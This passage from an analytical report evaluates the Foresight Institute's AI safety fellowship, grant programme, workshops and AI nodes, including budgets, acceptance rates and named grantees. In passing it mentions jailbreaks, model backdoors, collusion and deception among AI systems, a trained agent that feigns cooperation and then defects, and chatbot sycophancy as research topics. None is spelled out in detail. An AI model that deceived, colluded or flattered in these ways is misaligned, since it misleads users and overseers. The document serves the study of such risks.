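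It is less clear that the fellowship contributed to the work. The institute reported the ALMANACS paper and announced the 2024 cohort in the same newsletter, so if Emmons belonged to that cohort, he had finished the paper before his fellowship began. He also did not lack senior contacts, since his co-author Russell is one of the best-known researchers in AI.

### The "early-career" label

Several of the AI fellows, including Yampolskiy and Lemmer-Webber, were well established when the institute chose them. Lemmer-Webber became a fellow in 2021, after co-writing ActivityPub, which by 2020 was the most widely used web standard for decentralised social networks. Elton was earlier in his career. He became a fellow four years after finishing his doctorate in physics, while he was applying AI to medical scans at the US National Institutes of Health.

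Timing partly explains the mismatch. In the call that followed the 2020 class, the institute addressed "change-makers" in universities, companies and independent research and did not mention career stage. In July 2022 it similarly invited scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. In January 2023 it launched a separate Prodigy Fellowship for very young people, many of them teenagers, which suggests it did not see the main programme as one for beginners. By 2025 it was describing the main fellowship as one for "early-career talents". It would therefore be unfair to judge the choice of Yampolskiy or Lemmer-Webber by a label the institute seems to have adopted later.

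The early-career label is still loose. Foresight Institute's profile page, *Gavin Leech*, describes him as a co-founder of the research consultancy Arb Research with a doctorate from Bristol. That fits an early career, but he already had the means to do independent research.

### Selection or effect

As with Wilmer's company, the AI fellows' achievements may reflect whom the institute chose rather than what the fellowship did for them. The admission figures suggest that selection matters a good deal. By October 2022 the institute had received more than 150 applications for 2023. If few arrived later, it accepted about 40% of applicants. In its third-quarter update for 2023, the institute reported a 200% rise in applications for the next round. That would mean at least 450 applications for the 43 places in 2024, an acceptance rate of about 10%. If the reviewers can recognise talent at all,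 the 2024 fellows should achieve more on average than the 2023 fellows, even if the fellowship helped neither group.

Leech's work is also hard to credit to any one fellowship, because he has held several. He describes himself on the funding site Manifund as a fellow of three organisations, including Foresight, and he was a 2024 fellow at the International Strategy Forum. All four organisations could list his next paper as a success, and adding up their successes would then count it four times.

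The clearest evidence that the fellowship had an effect is the case of Isaak Freeman, a fellow whose track is unknown. In 2022 the institute provided its first J-1 visa, a US visa for exchange visitors, so that he could host Future Forum, a conference on the long-term future, in the Bay Area. The visa requires a sponsor, so the help was specific and made a difference to what he could do, though another organisation might have sponsored him. A record of similar cases among the AI fellows would be more useful than a list of their publications.

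The institute has also hoped to influence how fellows think. In 2022 it planned to introduce fellows in the natural sciences to ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to people who study existential risks. It also considered an oath committing fellows to beneficial technology and to reducing threats, but the current terms do not include one. The institute does not seem to have published any evaluation of the programme, such as a survey comparing fellows' priorities at the start and end of the year.

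Public testimony is also scarce, and no AI fellow appears to have written in detail about how the fellowship year affected them. The closest account is a blog post by the longevity researcher Cosmo Mielke, a 2017 fellow, about new ideas that came out of the institute's 2023 longevity conference. The post is some evidence that the institute's events are useful, but it concerns one conference six years after his fellowship.

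### Comparison with full-time programmes

Anthropic runs a four-month research fellowship with much more measurable output than Foresight's. Its fellows work on projects proposed by the company's researchers, with about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined the company full-time. One fellow developed a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, from only a few examples. Anthropic made this method a key part of the safeguards on its models.

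These figures do not measure the programme's effect exactly either. Some fellows would have published other research anyway, and working with fellows for four months also lets Anthropic assess them as potential hires. But the published projects came out of the programme itself, and the same cannot be said of Yampolskiy's paper or Götting's benchmark. Anthropic also accepts people without a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning. When someone with no papers produces one on AI safety within months, the programme is more likely to be the reason than it would be for an established professor.

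Nora Ammann, a Foresight fellow, co-founded PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from fields such as biology and physics into AI safety. The Foresight Institute helped fund its 2024 fellowship, a three-month programme in London with twelve fellows, most of them full-time. PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher. The organisers also named people whose careers they believed they had changed, such as Matthew Clarke, who moved from biomedical research to studying the inner workings of AI models. They admitted that the group needed to be closer and that fellows needed more support afterwards.

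Mentors have some reason to rate their own projects favourably, and the organisers' view of what would otherwise have happened is only a judgement. But PIBBSS makes specific claims that an outsider could check by asking Clarke. Foresight's news items are more modest and mostly report what a fellow did without claiming that the fellowship caused it, so they offer no claim about the fellowship's effect to check.

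The Cooperative AI Foundation funds doctoral students on topics very close to Secure AI, including how AI agents might secretly coordinate. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 177 applications, which staff and outside experts judged in two stages. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* adds that fellows receive yearly budgets for computing and conferences. Applicants submit a research proposal, so anyone who has it can later compare the plan with the results. Foresight fellows are free to change direction, which may be good for their research but leaves no fixed plan to compare with the results.

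A light programme's effect is also harder to measure, because detecting a small effect takes a large sample. Suppose half of the applicants good enough for Secure AI would publish important safety research within two years anyway, and the fellowship raises that to 60%. By the usual standards, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. That would take about 385 fellows and as many similar non-fellows, and at seven fellows a year, the programme would need 55 years to reach that number. If a full-time programme raised the share from 20% to 65%, fewer than 20 people in each group would probably be enough.

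The programme could be good value even if it changed the work of only one AI fellow in a class of seven, because the institute pays only for two trips and some staff time per fellow. By comparison, Open Philanthropy (2019), a large funder, recommended about $2.3 million over five years for eight doctoral students in machine learning, or roughly $290,000 each. To find out whether the programme changes fellows' work, the institute could ask each fellow which introductions led to a job, a grant or a joint project, and then ask the person they were introduced to whether they agree.

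## The grants, workshops and AI nodes around the fellowship

Most of the Foresight Institute's money for AI safety goes to grantees rather than fellows. The institute opened its first grant programme in August 2023, for three areas of AI safety that it considered underexplored. By autumn it had received more than 50 applications and approved two.

### The first two grants

Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö received $52,682 to build the first version of Aintelope, software that models human emotions and lets several AI agents cooperate. They wanted to study how an agent acquires values. Programmers usually give an agent a fixed goal, whereas people develop many of their values through feelings such as fear and attachment. If agents with similar internal signals learned to look after one another, researchers could try to work out which signals were responsible. However, the agents might not behave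 as well outside a simple simulated world.

Keenan Pepper received $70,000 for Embedded Agency Playgrounds, a set of virtual worlds for "embedded" agents. An embedded agent, unlike a chess program, is part of the world it acts in, so other agents can inspect it or interfere with it. Pepper mainly aimed to use trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to reproduce the results of the paper "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma".

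In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The paper's players are programs that can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

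Two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other. Löb's theorem solves this problem. It holds that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose P is provable. Each FairBot can then find a proof that the other will cooperate.
2. Each FairBot therefore cooperates, which makes P true.
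3. The formal system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot is also hard to exploit. If its opponent always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

A transformer would instead have to predict its opponent's move, so its cooperation would rest on a guess rather than a proof, and a developer could train an opponent to look cooperative and then defect. Pepper's project is therefore a useful test of the hope in *Gaming the Future* that AI agents could keep agreements by reading each other's code. If trained networks cannot do what FairBot does, this may only work for agents much simpler than the ones people use. The institute published its summaries of both projects within about two months of opening the programme, so the summaries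 describe plans rather than results.

### The four funding areas

In late 2024 the Foresight Institute expanded the programme to four areas and planned to give $1.5 million to $2 million a year.

- Security grants covered automated attacks that look for weaknesses, and capability-based systems inspired by seL4.
- Grants for multipolar scenarios covered collusion and deception among AI systems, and agents that fail to serve the people they act for.
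- Grants for automation covered AI tools for research and forecasting.
- Neurotechnology grants covered brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation.

Neurotechnology is the least obvious choice for a safety programme. The institute reasons that an emulated brain might have general intelligence like a person's and be easier to understand and align than other AI. The institute also supports "lo-fi" emulations, which use deep learning to imitate a brain from recordings and behaviour without copying every cell. These would be cheaper, but a model that matches a person in recorded situations may fail to do so in new ones. Even a perfect copy would inherit human faults, and anyone able to run thousands of copies would have the concentrated power that the institute wants to prevent.

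In July 2025 the Foresight Institute announced five new grants. Dawn Song of the University of California was to build a benchmark of how well leading AI systems find and exploit flaws in real software. Adam Binksmith's AI Village lets the public watch AI agents pursue loosely defined goals over long periods. Philip Shiu of Eon Systems planned to develop ways of predicting neurons' activity from their structure by recording clusters of about 25 cultured neurons and then mapping their connections and proteins. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so this is a very early step towards emulating one.

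Richard Mallah's grant was for a platform that detects and resolves conflicts between AI agents' decisions. The agents' makers would need to trust the platform instead of each other. That could make cooperation easier, but if many agents relied on the platform, it could become the kind of single point of failure that Duettmann lists among the dangers of a unipolar future. The fifth grant went to Zhonghao He and the Secure AI fellow Tianyi Alex Qiu.

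These awards show what the institute considers worth trying, but whether they reduce risk depends on how other people use the results. Song's benchmark could persuade a developer to delay a dangerous model or help maintainers find flaws before criminals do, but someone could also use it to train a better attacker. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) asks grantees to report twice a year on their spending and their progress against agreed milestones. Publishing those reports would let outsiders see which projects met their goals, though a project can meet all of them without reducing risk.

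### How much the institute planned and spent

The same 2025 rules set a budget of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, about three times the amount planned in late 2024. By June 2026, the budget had fallen to about $3 million, according to the programme's web page, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*.

| Date | Planned yearly total | Areas | Typical grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $1.5–2 million | Four | Not stated |
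| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | Four | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
| June 2026 | About $3 million | Seven | $10,000–100,000 |
| October 2026 | Not stated | Three calls for proposals | $30,000–100,000 |

The planned cut to safety work was probably larger than the difference between the totals, because the $3 million also had to cover longevity and molecular nanotechnology, where the institute does not judge applicants on AI safety. But the institute had also begun to offer grantees free offices and computing.

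Actual spending is easiest to check for 2024. Duettmann (2024), in *Partner with us on advancing high-impact technology in 2025*, told donors that the institute had given about $1.5 million in AI safety grants that year. Grantable's *The Foresight Institute*, a profile on a website for grant seekers, lists $779,000 in 11 grants because it counts only grants to organisations in the United States. Civic Intelligence's *The Foresight Institute*, which reproduces data from the institute's tax return, also lists $596,000 for recipients abroad and $93,500 for individuals in the United States, which brings the total to $1,468,345.

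A small part of this was not for AI safety research. The return lists "general purpose" grants of $20,000 to the Open Collective Foundation and $10,000 to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. But the accounts support Duettmann's figure. In Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026), the AI safety programme cost $1,521,588 including some management expenses, or 41% of the institute's spending that year. Grantable also shows no grants for 2023, but the return lists $856,909, so the institute's total giving rose by 71% in 2024.

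It is less certain that the institute gave away $5 million in 2025. At the end of 2024 it held $1.4 million that donors had reserved for AI safety, so to give that much it would have needed new donations or much of its other savings. It signed its 2024 tax return in November 2025, so the 2025 return should appear around the end of 2026 if it follows the same schedule.

The accounts have no separate line for the fellowship's cost, but the institute held $340,865 that donors had reserved for the fellowship. Fellows who need an income might hope for a grant, but individuals in the United States received only about 6% of the grant money in 2024, though some recipients abroad may also have been individuals. The largest grants in the United States went to Empiriqal ($145,419), the research organisation FAR AI ($107,110) and the University of Pennsylvania ($100,000).

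### Workshops and what followed them

The workshops bring fellows together with researchers who might hire or fund them. In July 2023, the Foresight Institute invited 60 researchers, including Jan Leike of OpenAI and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, to a two-day workshop in San Francisco on cryptography, security and AI. They formed working groups on problems such as collusion between AI systems, insecure hardware and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on a particular input. The groups produced seven proposals. Participants voted for the most promising, and Jamie Joyce's team won with its plan for mapping debates.

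The vote shows what a well-informed audience liked after two days, and an audience may prefer ideas that are easy to explain. A winning team also needs money and time to continue. The institute had no grant programme when the groups met, but it opened one a month later and eventually offered grants for work on collusion and secure hardware. The workshop may have influenced that choice, although *Gaming the Future* had already raised similar concerns.

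The Foresight Institute's workshop on whole brain emulation for AI safety, held in Oxford in May 2023, has clearer links to later work. The institute gave first prize to a comparison of methods for imaging the brain's structure and third prize to a proposal for using brain-computer interfaces in AI alignment. Barry Bentley, a fellow, was on both the first- and second-placed teams. The institute now lists Andrew Payne, from the winning team, as a grantee and a member of E11 Bio, a brain-mapping organisation. Niccolò Zanichelli, from the third-placed team, co-wrote an institute-funded 2025 report on the state of brain emulation. These links don't prove that either team carried out its proposal.

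In 2024 the Foresight Institute earned $580,641 from events, including its conferences, which nearly covered the $610,730 it spent on them before staff costs. Its plans for 2026 included workshops on "secure and sovereign AI" in Berlin on 18 and 19 July and on AI for science in San Francisco in late September. It also planned Vision Weekends in Puerto Rico in February, London in June and San Francisco in November.

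### The AI nodes

In November 2025 the institute tied its grants to two new offices, which it calls AI nodes. According to Foresight Institute's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*, it would favour applicants who wanted to take part in a node and would accept requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. It would also favour projects that use AI to do most of the work. The nodes are meant to counter the concentration of computing power, talent and decision-making in a few organisations.

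Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* lists seven areas of work. Four are security, private AI, cooperation between AI systems, and tools for science and forecasting, and the other three apply AI to neurotechnology, longevity and molecular nanotechnology. People can apply for free office space or computing without a grant, which makes the nodes useful to fellows who already have a salary.

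Both nodes opened on 1 April 2026, the date the institute had advertised. Royes describes the first two months in Berlin in *A Node Manager's Diary April and May*. Residents shared a weekly lunch and discussed their work, and one of them ran a 12-hour workshop on building AI agents for research. Grantee Aurélien Nicolas led a discussion of trustworthy AI agents. He works on cryptographic identities for agents, so that people can tell which agent sent a piece of data and hold someone accountable for it. Two visitors from Ocean Protocol began discussing whether the node could host one of their brain-scanning devices at the July workshop.

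Bradley Royes manages the Berlin node and has an interest in its success, but he gives names and dates that others could check. Foresight Institute's event page for the San Francisco launch, *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*, records 267 attendees and invites past and present fellows and grantees. Attendance is a reasonable sign of interest, but it is little evidence of what people produced afterwards.

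The institute has changed the application deadlines several times. Applications first closed on 31 December 2025 and then at the end of each month, but by June 2026 the deadlines were quarterly. In the autumn, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* announced a single round closing on 31 October, with about three months for review, so applicants should hear around the end of January 2027. The institute has also added a partner node in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI, and it invites other groups to set up and run their own nodes.

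The October round has three parts. The first is "local compute", meaning computers that individuals or communities own and control. The second covers coordination and accountability, including insurance against AI risks, and the third covers AI for biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Security is no longer a separate heading, though it is central to the fellowship's AI track. Grantees must publish their code, data and results, whereas in June the institute allowed exceptions. Openness fits the aim of spreading access to AI, but a strict rule would be a poor fit for security research because it could give attackers a head start.

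The nodes are very small compared with the companies they are meant to counterbalance. A $100,000 grant would pay for less than seven months of computing for one person at the rate Anthropic spends on each of its research fellows. The institute cannot match that scale, but local computers could still help people keep private data away from large companies and continue working if a provider cuts them off. The institute could show whether the nodes are reducing dependence on those companies by publishing how much computing residents do on its machines and what they would otherwise have used.

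### Fellows who were also grantees

Fellows and grantees meet often, since the institute pays for both to attend workshops and gives fellows priority at the nodes. Some fellows, including Nora Ammann and Dean Thomas, have also received grants for their projects. Another fellow, Isaak Freeman, co-wrote the brain emulation report. The grantees also include Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Gaming the Future*, and Gernot Heiser, a leading developer of seL4. The institute funds people who share its ideas, and it asks applicants to disclose any connection to it.

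Counting the overlap is difficult because the lists of grantees are incomplete. Pepper is missing from both the June and the autumn versions, although he received one of the first two grants. The June version names He but not Qiu, who shared his award. Abhinav Singh, a Secure AI fellow by autumn 2025, is also missing from both versions, but he may still have received a grant.

Qiu and He's project concerns value lock-in, in which a society's current moral mistakes become permanent. Suppose 60% of people hold one moral view and 40% another, and a chatbot trained on their writing supports the majority. If each new version of the chatbot persuades a tenth of the remaining minority to switch, the minority will shrink to about 14% after ten versions, even though nobody has found a better argument. If the majority was wrong, fewer people will be left to point it out.

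By July 2025 the two researchers had published evidence of such effects and designed a change to language models meant to reduce them. The grant was for building and testing that change. The researchers also wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy can preserve disagreement by confirming everyone's existing opinion, while lock-in can remove it, but both leave people with fewer reasons to reconsider. Testing the change will be hard because people also converge when the evidence settles a question, and a good test would have to separate that from the chatbot's influence.

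The institute's 2025 rules excluded "general AI alignment research", and this project comes close to that. The institute may have accepted it as work on how people and AI systems influence each other. According to the Foresight Institute event page *Computing Human Ideal Preference, Breaking AI Feedback Loops*, Qiu has also spoken to one of the institute's seminar groups on the related question of how AI should help people whose preferences are still forming under its influence.

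Qiu's grant probably came before his fellowship. The institute announced the grant while applications for the 2026 fellowship were still open, and its website did not list him among the six Secure AI fellows that autumn but did by summer 2026. The order is uncertain because the site's lists of fellows are undated and may be incomplete. If the grant did come first, the fellowship did not help him win it, and the institute chose a fellow whose work it had already reviewed and funded. His Foresight Institute profile, *Tianyi Alex Qiu*, also mentions best-paper awards at a major language-technology conference in 2025 and a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and a fellowship at Anthropic.
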